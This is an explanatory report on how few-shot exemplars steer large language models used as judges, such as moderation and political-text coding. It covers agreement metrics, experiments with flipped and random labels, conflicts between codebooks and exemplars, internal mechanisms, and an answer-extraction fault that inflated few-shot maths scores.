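# Steering the judgements of large language models with few-shot examples

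## What is a few-shot example, and how can it steer a judgement?

A few-shot example is an input that someone puts into a large language model's prompt together with the answer they want for it. The new case comes after it, with the answer left blank for the model to fill in. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, calls such an example an exemplar, and the two words mean the same thing here. A prompt with no exemplars is zero-shot, a prompt with one is one-shot, and a prompt with a small number of them is few-shot.

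People use exemplars for many tasks, including translation and arithmetic. This report mainly concerns tasks where a model makes a judgement in place of a person, such as marking an essay, taking down a forum post, or assigning diagnostic codes to a patient's notes. A model used this way is a judge. Whoever runs the judge usually has a stock of cases that humans have already decided, the exemplar pool, and picks a few of them to put in the prompt.

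### How the prompt changes the answer

A language model continues text. Given a sequence of words, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the computation again. Everything in the prompt feeds into those probabilities, solved cases included. One of the smallest demonstrations in the survey by Schulhoff and colleagues has three lines:

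```
2+2: four
4+5: nine
8+0:
```

The prompt contains no instruction, but the likely continuation is "eight" rather than "8", because the two sums above have their answers spelled out. In another of their prompts, the pair "Night: Noche" followed by "Morning:" is enough to request a translation into Spanish.

This is called in-context learning. The contents of the prompt change the model's behaviour without changing its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that determine how the model computes. An engineer can also use solved cases for fine-tuning, which means training the model further on labelled cases. This alters the weights and so affects every later prompt. Exemplars affect only the prompts that contain them, so somebody running a moderation queue can easily swap one case for another and see the effect on the next comment. However, the model has to process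 the exemplars again with every new item.

### A moderator's prompt

Suppose the moderator of a gardening forum wants a model to sort comments into those that stay and those that go. With an instruction alone, the prompt might look like this:

```
Decide whether this comment may stay on our gardening forum.
Remove comments that are hostile.

Comment: Anyone who prunes in July has never grown a tomato.
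Decision:
```

The model might answer with a single word, a paragraph of considerations, "borderline", or a suggestion to keep the comment and warn its writer. That is a problem if the forum's software expects one of two words. The bigger problem is that the word "hostile" doesn't settle how to judge this comment, which is a jab at whoever recommended July pruning but also, loosely, gardening advice.

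Now the moderator adds three comments from the pool, with the decisions they received:

```
Decide whether this comment may stay on our gardening forum.
Remove comments that are hostile.

Comment: Terrible advice. Prune in July and you will lose the whole crop.
Decision: keep

Comment: You have no idea what you are doing. Buy plastic plants.
Decision: remove

Comment: Oh good, another genius who has read half a seed packet.
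Decision: remove

Comment: Anyone who prunes in July has never grown a tomato.
Decision:
```

The labels set the output format, which is one lower-case word. They also suggest that only two answers are permitted, which makes "borderline" much less likely. Finally, they give some information about where the line falls: scorn is allowed for a piece of advice but not for the person who gave it, and sarcasm counts even without a swear word.

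The moderator could have written all that down as a rule, but often nobody has. On the social network Bluesky, human moderators assign the labels for rude, intolerant and threatening posts. The labels are public, but the detailed rules the moderators work from are not. When Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tried to put Bluesky's policy into a prompt for *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, they could supply detailed rules only for the labels that an outside company's software assigns. General instructions also work least well for local rules. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025), a study of moderation on Reddit, reports that instruction-following models reach only moderate accuracy there and struggle with rules that belong to one community, as opposed to near-universal ones against incivility and hate speech.

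Three cases are very little evidence, though. The comment that stayed is the only one that criticises a remark, but it is also the only one that contains gardening advice. The labels therefore fit both "remove attacks on people" and "keep anything with gardening advice in it". These rules give opposite answers for the July comment, and nothing in the prompt shows which one the moderator meant. Adding a fourth case, in which a comment with sound advice and a personal insult is marked "remove", would rule out the second. The moderator may also have accidentally suggested how often to remove comments, since two of the three answers are "remove" and a model can pick up on that proportion.

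### When the right answer is somebody's decision

Unlike 8+0, the question of whether to keep the July comment has no single answer that anyone can check. Another forum, with thicker-skinned members, could keep it, and neither forum would be wrong. The standard for such judgements is what particular people would decide, so a model's answer is "correct" only in the sense that it matches their decision.

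It therefore matters whose decisions they are. Majumdar and colleagues built a test set of 4,000 Bluesky posts. Two of the co-authors labelled each post independently, and a third settled the disagreements. They report that no expert moderators took part. A model that does well on this test agrees with a few researchers' reading of Bluesky's policy, but it may not agree with the people who moderate Bluesky.

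This also makes the word "steer" ambiguous. If the gardening moderator adds the three exemplars and the model then decides 12 of the next 100 comments differently than it would have without them, the exemplars have changed its answers. But if six of those changes were from wrong to right and six from right to wrong, the model's score stays the same. A score can also rise without the model getting any closer to the moderator's judgement, if the labels used for scoring came from hired annotators who understood "hostile" differently from the moderator. An experiment can demonstrate one of these effects and leave the others open, so it is worth checking what the researchers compared.

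### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of items on which the judge's answer matches the reference answer. It works badly when one answer is rare. In a random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues judged only 2.7% unsafe. A judge that labelled every post safe would be 97.3% accurate on that sample but would miss every unsafe post.

For such cases researchers report precision and recall. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that were right; recall is the share of the truly bad items that the judge flagged. The F1 score combines them:

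F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so the judge that flags nothing scores zero. On the random posts, everything Bluesky's own moderation system flagged deserved the flag (a precision of 1.00), but it missed about seven bad posts in eight (a recall of 0.12). Its F1 score is 0.22, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.56.

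F1 takes one set of labels as the truth. Cohen's kappa treats both raters alike, and it also corrects for luck, since two people who tossed coins would still agree about half the time. The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters, who might be two moderators or a moderator and a model, judge the same 100 comments. Both accept 35 of the comments and both reject another 35. Of the remaining 30, 15 are accepted only by the first rater and 15 only by the second. Observed agreement is 70 out of 100, or 0.70. Each rater accepts 50 comments and rejects 50, so if their decisions were independent, they would both accept a comment with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and both reject it with the same probability. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which means that the raters' agreement is only two-fifths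 of the way from chance to perfect.

The correction for chance matters much more when one answer is rare. Suppose each of two raters removes 3 comments out of 100, and they never pick the same one. They agree on 94 comments, but chance agreement is 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03, or about 0.942, so kappa is slightly below zero. This reflects their lack of agreement on which comments to remove, the decision that mattered. Because kappa depends on how common each answer is, values from different datasets are hard to compare. For ordered scores, such as essay grades from 1 to 6, researchers often use quadratic weighting, which penalizes disagreements by the square of the gap, so a disagreement of two grades is penalized four times as much as a disagreement of one.

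A model's kappa with the experts is hard to interpret without knowing the experts' kappa with each other. The two co-authors who labelled the Bluesky posts reached 0.813, which is high. Majumdar and colleagues then took posts on which two models had disagreed, and two of the authors independently judged whether either model, both or neither had made the better decision. Their kappa was 0.27. The tasks differ, so the two kappas aren't directly comparable, but the drop suggests that even careful people who know the policy disagree on contested posts. An exemplar drawn from such posts reflects one person's answer, and a colleague might have labelled it differently.

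### Similarity between texts

Much of the research on exemplars measures how similar two texts are with an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers called its embedding. The model is trained to give similar lists to texts with related meanings. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and similarity is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two arrows. To calculate it, one multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the lengths of both arrows. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24/25, or 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), it gives 0, so they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. A common use of this measure is retrieval, which means choosing exemplars for each new item by their similarity to it.

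Similar texts may deserve different verdicts. "Prune in July and you will lose the whole crop" probably lies close to "Anyone who prunes in July has never grown a tomato", because both are about July pruning, but the moderator may well want to keep one and remove the other. Majumdar and colleagues collected the 1,000 unflagged Bluesky posts closest in meaning to posts the platform had flagged. Human annotators judged 34.6% of them unsafe, around thirteen times the rate among random posts. Similarity to a flagged post is therefore a strong hint that a post is unsafe, although about two-thirds of these similar posts were harmless.

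### Where the term comes from

The term "few-shot learning" is older than large language models. In machine learning it had long meant training a system on a handful of labelled cases, which normally involved changing its parameters. The sense used here comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. The standard method at the time was to fine-tune a model separately for each task, typically on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues pointed out that people usually need only a short instruction or a couple of demonstrations. They tested GPT-3 with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as would fit in its prompt, usually between 10 and 100, and did not update its weights in any of these conditions. They credited earlier work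 on GPT-2 with a first attempt at this approach.

Some of what Brown and colleagues saw was an effect of format, as in the moderator's prompt. In the LAMBADA test, a model has to supply the last word of a passage. A model that simply continues text has no indication that the passage must end there, so it also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. Brown and colleagues rewrote the items as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put several solved ones first, so that GPT-3 could infer that exactly one word was wanted. Accuracy rose from 76% to 86%, although it was lower with a single solved item than with none.

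They were careful about the word "learning", and wrote that their terms were meant to stay neutral on whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. Schulhoff and colleagues call the word misleading, because the examples may only specify which of the model's existing skills the user wants.

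## What does a model take from the examples it is shown?

The moderator's three solved comments show the model an output format, the two permitted answers, and the sort of text to expect, which is short, irritable remarks about gardening. The pairing of each comment with its decision also hints at the rule. If accuracy rises after the moderator adds examples, any of these four things could be the reason. To tell them apart, researchers corrupt one, leave the others unchanged, and measure how much accuracy falls.

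### Spoiling one ingredient at a time

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known tests of this kind in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, classification and multiple-choice questions from up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. To remove the rule from the examples, they kept every input but replaced its label with one drawn at random from the permitted labels. In the gardening prompt, this would mean tossing a coin to label each comment "keep" or "remove".

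With random labels, scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, and the prompts generally did better than prompts with no examples. Min and colleagues then made every label wrong. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification but kept 97% of the gain from correct examples on multiple-choice questions.

Changing other parts of the exemplars often reduced performance more. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection of text, most of the models they tested lost between 3 and 16 points. When they replaced the labels with random English words, so that the exemplars no longer showed the permitted answers, models that predict the label directly lost 5 to 16 points. The format also mattered, since a prompt with only the inputs or only the labels did about as well as a prompt with no exemplars, or worse.

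More recent evidence suggests that models treat the labels as a list of permitted answers. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models eight descriptions of cats and dogs, each with a nonsense label drawn from "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". When labelling a new description of a dog, the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on the five nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog". These were base models with at most 8 billion parameters and no training in following instructions, so a current commercial judge might be less restricted to the labels it is shown. Still, a moderator who wants "refer to a colleague" as a third option should probably not rely on examples that show only the other two.

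### Random labels against flipped labels

The random-label result shows that the models got the right rule from somewhere other than the pairings. Training is the obvious candidate, since a model trained on countless film reviews has already learned what "positive" means. Many people also concluded that models ignore the answers in their exemplars, but the experiment can't show that, because random labels don't contain any competing rule. A model that could learn from pairings would find nothing consistent to learn, and might well fall back on its training. The averages also hide some large effects, such as GPT-J's loss of nearly 14 points on one dataset of financial news.

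Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped the labels in the prompt, so that every positive review was labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive", but still scored the models' answers against the original labels. A model that ignores the examples therefore scores as well as it did before the flip, and one that follows them scores far below 50%. A score of about 50% means that the examples have disrupted the model's usual labelling without teaching it the flipped labels.

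With 16 exemplars per class, accuracy for OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, because it mostly followed the exemplars even when they contradicted the ordinary meaning of the words. Small models hardly changed their answers. Wei and colleagues also tried labels with no relevant meaning, "foo" and "bar", so that a model could learn the rule only from the pairings of inputs and labels. Compared with ordinary labels, these reduced accuracy very little in large models but a lot in small ones.

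"Larger language models do in-context learning differently" concludes that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges with scale, but that is too simple to explain its own results. When the labels in the examples were flipped, the accuracy of the original GPT-3, a large model, dropped to chance but no lower. Training also mattered, since the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell to as little as 31%, while the versions that Google had further trained to follow instructions never went clearly below chance. Those versions were better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", but less likely to follow flipped labels and call a good review "negative".

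Later experiments make the size threshold even less clear. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models tested, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks about understanding a given text. Kossen and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that flipping the labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models perform significantly worse. But Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, argues that models of 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot learn flipped labels at all. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. However, that rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so any model would score zero. The paper's ordinary accuracy figures are more useful.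 With eight examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 92.5% of one set of film reviews right when the labels were correct and 47.4% when they were flipped. The flipped labels changed its answers, but it followed them only about half the time.

So the two results don't really conflict. Correct labels add little when the model already knows the rule, but consistent wrong labels can still pull it away from that rule. A model can easily use prior knowledge to label film reviews, but it is much less likely to know how a particular forum defines sarcasm. In that case, the pairing of texts with labels may be the only part of the prompt that conveys the definition.

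### Exemplars as evidence about a rule

One theory explains both results with the same piece of arithmetic. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that most documents stick to a theme. To predict the next word of a short biography, it helps to have worked out that the document is a biography, and that nationality tends to follow name. They call such a hidden theme a concept. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", a model that has inferred the concept from the first two people will continue with "Polish". Their formula is

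p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The integral is a weighted average of the output predictions under each concept the model has available. Each prediction is weighted by the probability of its concept given the prompt, and exemplars work by shifting these weights.

For a moderator, the concepts would be rules. Suppose, as an idealised case, that a model considers only two of them. It gives a lenient rule a probability of 0.8 and a strict rule 0.2. The moderator then adds an exemplar in which a borderline comment gets the label "remove". Under the lenient rule, a comment like that would be removed with probability 0.2, and under the strict rule with probability 0.9. Bayes' theorem says to multiply each rule's starting probability by the probability it gave to what happened, and then to rescale so that the results add up to one:

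strict: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

lenient: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16

p(strict | exemplar) = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.16) = 0.53

A second borderline removal raises the probability of the strict rule to 0.84. The model also becomes more likely to remove a new borderline comment. The chance was 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.34, before any examples, and it rises to 0.57 after one example and 0.78 after two.

If the exemplar is a comment full of threats, which both rules would remove with the same probability, both products shrink by the same factor. The rescaling cancels that factor, and the probability of the strict rule stays at 0.2. The exemplar therefore provides no evidence about which rule applies, even if its label is correct, though it might still help with the format. But a borderline comment that the moderator *kept* is very informative. The probability of keeping it was 0.1 under the strict rule and 0.8 under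 the lenient one, so the probability of the strict rule falls from 0.2 to 0.03.

The same calculation can explain the effects of flipped and random labels. Suppose a model starts with odds of a million to one against "positive" meaning negative, and each flipped review is nine times as likely under this flipped rule as under the normal one. Seven flipped reviews multiply the odds of the flipped rule by 9 to the power of 7, about 4.8 million, which makes it more likely than the normal rule. If a coin toss decides each label instead, about half the reviews multiply the odds by nine and the other half divide them by nine. The odds end up roughly where they began, and the model keeps using the normal rule.

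Real models do not behave this neatly. After seeing 32 exemplars with flipped labels, the original GPT-3 was only guessing. Xie and colleagues prove that predictions become optimal as exemplars accumulate, but only under restrictive assumptions: the model has fitted its training text perfectly, the right concept is among those available to it, and that concept is distinct enough from its rivals. If the model starts by giving a forum's rule zero probability, no number of exemplars will raise it, because they can only multiply that zero. Xie and colleagues' experiments used small networks and synthetic text that they had generated from hidden concepts.

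Direct tests of whether models update their beliefs by Bayes' rule have given mixed results. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that models' predictions from a series of coin flips in the prompt were consistent with Bayesian updating, and that most errors came from bad starting probabilities. When the prompt stated the coin's bias, the models tended to ignore the statement and rely on the flips. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares models' updates with those the theorem predicts in five model families, and finds a closer match in larger and more capable models. But Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested a wider range of scenarios and found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they revise their beliefs in context. Coin flips are very simple evidence, which may explain part of the difference.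 The theory seems reasonable for guessing which examples will be informative, but not reliable enough to calculate how many are needed.

### What happens inside the network

Other researchers have looked for the mechanism by which models use the examples. Most language models are transformers, which contain many small components called attention heads. At each token, a head weights every earlier token and passes along information from each in proportion to its weight.

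*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) studies induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever came after it. If "remove" followed an earlier "Decision:", the head makes "remove" more likely after the next one. This could explain how a model picks up a format or a habit of giving one answer, but copying alone is not enough to judge a new comment.

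Todd and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found heads that do something more abstract. They ran a model on many prompts for one task, such as giving the capital of a country, and recorded each head's average output. Then they shuffled the labels in the prompts, which made the model fail, and substituted the recorded averages one head at a time to see which restored the right answer. A small set of heads accounted for most of the recovery. The sum of their average outputs is a list of numbers called a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's internal state could make the model carry out the task on a prompt with no examples. The vector holds something like "give the capital" in a form that works on new inputs.

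In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. They disabled heads by replacing their outputs with an average, then measured accuracy on prompts with ten exemplars. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy severely. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads that did not also act as function-vector heads reduced it little more than disabling heads at random. Earlier work had credited induction heads with in-context learning largely because it measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, rather than few-shot accuracy. The two mechanisms seem related, as many function-vector heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training.

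A function vector is close to a weighted sum with one term per exemplar. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted each exemplar's contribution separately and rebuilt the full vector from them with high accuracy. The weights can favour unambiguous exemplars. In one task, the model had to turn verbs into the past tense, but seven of the ten exemplars were ambiguous, such as "cut, cut", which fits both "give the past tense" and "repeat the word". When the researchers stopped the exemplars from exchanging information, the three unambiguous ones received 32% of the attention that went to exemplars, about their share by number. In the intact model, they received 61%.

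This resembles the arithmetic above, in which a case that fits both rules does not help to choose between them. It also suggests that the gardening moderator's comment with sound advice and a personal insult would be a useful example, because the two rules would judge it differently. However, Wang and colleagues studied toy tasks that map one word to another, mainly in a model of about 2 billion parameters, so a large judge may not weigh contested forum comments in the same way.

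### When the written rules and the examples disagree

Most real prompts include both examples and a codebook, the written definitions that tell annotators how to label items. The two usually support the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which of them the model used, or whether it relied only on the category's name. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) separates these sources using three sets of human-labelled political texts. The sets contain sentences from party manifestos, sorted into 49 policy categories; American news reports about protests; and reports of political violence in Pakistan, sorted into 12 categories.

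They first tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, without exemplars. They moved every definition in the codebook to a different label, so that the definition of a rally might appear under "march", and asked the model to apply the codebook as written. It rarely did. On the protest reports, 10.75% of its answers followed the new definitions and 55.80% followed the original meaning of the labels. Picking at random among the eight protest labels would have matched the new definitions 12.5% of the time. The figures for political violence were 12.87% and 20.93%, and for manifestos 3.24% and 30.25%. Most of the remaining answers matched neither. In a smaller test, Llama-3.3-70B, ten times the size, also followed the original meanings more often than the new definitions on all three datasets.

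Fine-tuning did not fix this. It made models better at reproducing past decisions but hardly any better at following the definitions they were given. Mishra and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the human-labelled texts, and both became more accurate under the normal codebook. Under the scrambled codebook, agreement with the original labels rose by 4.63 to 29.44 points in all six combinations of model and dataset, but agreement with the supplied definitions rose reliably in only one, by 1.96 points.

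It is easy to over-read this part of the study. As Mishra and colleagues point out, the scrambling leaves every category's meaning intact and only changes its name, so it tests whether a model will adopt remapped labels. It doesn't test whether a model can learn a new boundary. A moderator who writes "sarcasm counts as hostile" is moving a boundary, and isn't asking anyone to call kept comments "removed". Definitions also clearly help when they agree with the labels. On the violence reports, replacing a bare list of label names with the full codebook raised Mistral's score from 0.449 to 0.548. (The scores here are weighted F1, which is the F1 for each category averaged according to how common the category is.)

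Next they added exemplars under the normal codebook and compared ways of choosing them. One was to retrieve the texts most similar to the new item from the whole pool, 8 for manifestos, 10 for protests and 20 for violence. Another was to retrieve the two most similar texts within each category, so that every category with labelled texts had exemplars. A third was to pick at random. They also dropped the language model altogether and let the exemplars from the whole pool vote, with the most common label winning. This old method is called nearest-neighbour classification. These are the scores on the test sets:

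| Method | Manifestos, Mistral-7B | Protests, Mistral-7B | Violence, Mistral-7B | Manifestos, Llama-70B | Protests, Llama-70B | Violence, Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook, no exemplars | 0.404 | 0.658 | 0.548 | 0.485 | 0.652 | 0.704 |
| Codebook, random exemplars | 0.396 | 0.615 | 0.635 | 0.490 | 0.610 | 0.732 |
| Codebook, retrieval within each category | 0.513 | 0.668 | 0.719 | 0.527 | 0.644 | 0.767 |
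| Codebook, retrieval from the whole pool | 0.551 | 0.677 | 0.774 | 0.570 | 0.639 | 0.806 |
| Retrieval from the whole pool, no codebook | 0.555 | 0.710 | 0.778 | 0.610 | 0.685 | 0.805 |
| Vote of the retrieved exemplars, no language model | 0.515 | 0.649 | 0.760 | 0.515 | 0.649 | 0.760 |

Retrieval from the whole pool helped a great deal on manifestos and violence, and little or not at all on protests. It generally beat retrieval within each category, even though retrieving by category put 98 exemplars into the manifesto prompt instead of 8. With equal numbers of exemplars, it still did better on manifestos and violence. Random exemplars were always worse than similar ones, and on protests they lowered scores. On the violence reports, however, they raised Mistral's score from 0.548 to 0.635, more than a third of the way to its score with retrieved exemplars.

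The last row casts doubt on the idea that the language model is reasoning from precedent. On manifestos and violence, the simple vote, which counts labels without reading the codebook, recovered 74% to 93% of what Mistral had gained from retrieval. The same calculation for Llama-70B gives roughly 35% to 55%, so the larger model was adding considerably more of its own.

The models improved on the vote mainly in the hard cases. When all the retrieved exemplars had the same label, the vote did at least as well as either model. When the two leading labels were nearly tied in similarity, the vote was right on 28.9% of the manifesto sentences and Mistral on 47.6%. A close neighbour could still mislead Mistral. A sentence from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru said that everyone should benefit as the economy improves. The human coders had labelled it "market regulation", which was also the label of one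 of the eight exemplars, but Mistral answered "economic growth", the label of the most similar exemplar. Some of the retrieval gain came from having other sentences of the same manifesto in the pool. When Mishra and colleagues excluded those, Mistral's score fell from 0.551 to 0.483.

The final experiment set the exemplars against the codebook. Mishra and colleagues took one common pair of labels in each dataset, such as "protest" and "rally", and swapped them in the definitions, in the exemplars, or in both. The texts in the prompt and their order stayed the same. In this table, each score measures agreement with whatever mapping the definitions gave:

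| Definitions | Exemplar labels | Manifestos, Mistral-7B | Protests, Mistral-7B | Violence, Mistral-7B | Manifestos, Llama-70B | Protests, Llama-70B | Violence, Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.551 | 0.677 | 0.774 | 0.570 | 0.639 | 0.806 |
| Original | Swapped | 0.466 | 0.515 | 0.455 | 0.543 | 0.566 | 0.430 |
| Swapped | Original | 0.415 | 0.221 | 0.370 | 0.433 | 0.279 | 0.392 |
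| Swapped | Swapped | 0.529 | 0.567 | 0.739 | 0.563 | 0.597 | 0.793 |

Examples that contradict the definitions lower the score in every column, and relabelling them to match the new definitions recovers most of the loss. The scores for manifestos change the least, partly because only about 18% of those texts belonged to the swapped pair, compared with 87% of the protest reports and 51% of the violence reports.

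The share of answers that switched is a more direct measure. Among the texts that Llama-70B had originally put in one of the two categories, swapping the exemplar labels moved 71% of manifesto sentences, 69% of protest reports and 89% of violence reports to the other category when the prompt contained only exemplars. When the prompt also contained the original codebook, the figures were 9%, 20% and 79%. So written definitions can keep a large model from following contrary exemplars, but they barely did so for the violence reports. The switches are also decent evidence that a modern instruction-trained model learns from the pairing of texts with labels, since only the labels in the exemplars had changed.

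Part of the resistance to new definitions comes from the category names. When the researchers replaced the names with neutral identifiers, while the examples still contradicted the swapped definitions, Mistral's score rose from 0.221 to 0.480 on the protest reports but only from 0.370 to 0.400 on the violence reports.

Exemplars with outdated labels can be worse than no exemplars. With the swapped definitions and no exemplars, Llama-70B scored 0.470 on protests and 0.562 on violence. With exemplars that still had their original labels, it scored 0.279 and 0.392. Results for Mistral were mixed. Exemplars with the old labels helped it on two of the three datasets, perhaps because they were still right about every category outside the swapped pair. But an organisation that renames or rearranges its categories and edits only the codebook could easily end up with a judge that keeps applying the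 old scheme.

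## On which tasks do examples still improve performance?

Arithmetic problems, trivia questions and date calculations have answers that anyone can check, so a higher score means the model got more answers right, as long as the scoring works. This makes them the easiest tasks on which to measure how much examples help. It is harder to determine whether examples bring a model's judgements closer to those of experts.

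*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide to building systems with language models, gives a common explanation of when examples matter. It says that prompts without examples work on tasks that were common in the model's training, and fail on new formats, specialised labelling schemes and tasks with ambiguous instructions. If so, examples should help when they supply information missing from both the instruction and the model's training. The guide doesn't test this, but experiments from 2020 to 2026 allow a rough check.

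### General knowledge in 2020

Brown and colleagues asked GPT-3 general-knowledge questions and gave it no documents to consult. These are the percentages it answered correctly:

| Test | No examples | One example | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |

The examples were other questions drawn at random from the same collection, so they would rarely have contained the fact needed to answer a new question. Yet the score on WebQuestions nearly tripled. Brown and colleagues suggest that its questions, or the style of its answers, were unlike GPT-3's training text, and that the examples let the model adapt. Their suggestion fits the explanation well, although they didn't test it separately.

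The few-shot scores also had a small advantage because, where a test came with spare questions, the researchers tried several numbers of examples on those and used the number that scored best. GPT-3 had no special training in following instructions, so the examples may have given it help that a later model could get from a one-sentence instruction. Even in 2020, the benefit was uneven. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a story or a set of instructions, few-shot prompting raised the score only from 78.9% to 79.3%.

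### Hundreds of examples

GPT-3's prompt could hold only 2,048 tokens. Later models accept much longer prompts, and researchers now also study many-shot in-context learning, which uses hundreds of examples or more. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, tried up to 300 with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 200 questions from each of six benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

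| Benchmark | No examples | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 54.5 | 62.5 | 60.5 | 58.5 |
| Logical fallacies | 78.0 | 81.5 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| Spatial directions | 66.5 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 90.0 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.0 |
| Social situations | 77.5 | 78.0 | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| Fact checking | 80.5 | 81.5 | 86.5 | 85.5 |
| Average | 74.5 | 76.9 | 77.8 | 76.9 |

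Two hundred examples produced 40 more correct answers out of 1,200, a modest gain for a very long prompt, and going from 100 to 300 examples added nothing on average. Within a row, half a point is a single question, so most of the variation is probably noise. Krazius and colleagues found no significant difference between the best and second-best methods on any benchmark where they could compare them. But the second-best method was often another prompt with examples, so this doesn't establish whether examples are better than none.

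The passage questions fit the explanation, since the passage contains everything the model needs and the examples didn't help. The maths result is harder to explain. The model gained 8 points from the first hundred examples, though half of that gain was gone at 300. It was instructed to give only the letter of the right option, without any working, so the examples can't have shown it how to solve anything. They may have conveyed something about how the questions were written, but the experiment doesn't show what.

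### A scoring fault in school mathematics

In mathematics, researchers often use exemplars that include the working as well as the answer. This is called chain-of-thought prompting, and it was a standard way to improve older models' results. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked whether newer models still need such exemplars. They tested open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on two collections of problems, GSM8K (1,319 grade-school word problems) and MATH (5,000 problems from high-school competitions). Every prompt, with or without exemplars, told the model to reason step by step and to put its final answer in a box, written in the typesetting language LaTeX as `\boxed{6}`, for example.

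The researchers found that a fault in the scoring had made eight exemplars seem to help on GSM8K. Widely used evaluation software took the last number in the model's output as its answer. Suppose a grove had 15 trees, workers planted some more, and now there are 21. Asked how many they planted, a model might write "They planted `\boxed{6}` trees, which brings the grove to 21." The software would take 21 as the answer and mark it wrong. Exemplars that end with "So the answer is 6" teach the model to put the answer last, so the software extracts the right number.

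Cheng and colleagues changed the scoring script to read the number in the box. Zero-shot scores on GSM8K then rose substantially and overtook the few-shot scores. That first comparison was uneven because they had corrected only the zero-shot results, but they used the corrected scoring for every prompt in their later comparisons of exemplars.

They also tested what the exemplars had contributed under the faulty scoring by masking progressively more of them. They first replaced each exemplar's question with "xxx", then the question and the working but not the closing phrase "So the answer is", and finally everything. Accuracy dropped at each step. The closing phrase alone still helped somewhat, but with everything masked, scores fell back to the uncorrected zero-shot level. A large part of the apparent benefit therefore came from where the answer appeared.

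With the scoring fixed, they looked for exemplars that would improve the reasoning itself. They tried seven ways of choosing eight exemplars, including picking at random, and most combinations of model and method did the same as or worse than the prompt without exemplars. Varying the number of exemplars occasionally helped on GSM8K, by around 0.2 points. They also replaced the traditional worked answers with ones written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. These generally did better than the traditional exemplars, but they beat the prompt without exemplars in only a few cases, such as when Qwen2.5-72B was given six of them on MATH.

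A ceiling effect is only a partial explanation, and only for GSM8K. *EffiReason-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured 90.6% on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-7B without exemplars, but the same model got only 75.0% on a 500-problem subset of MATH. Exemplars helped least on the harder problems, even though there was plenty of room for improvement.

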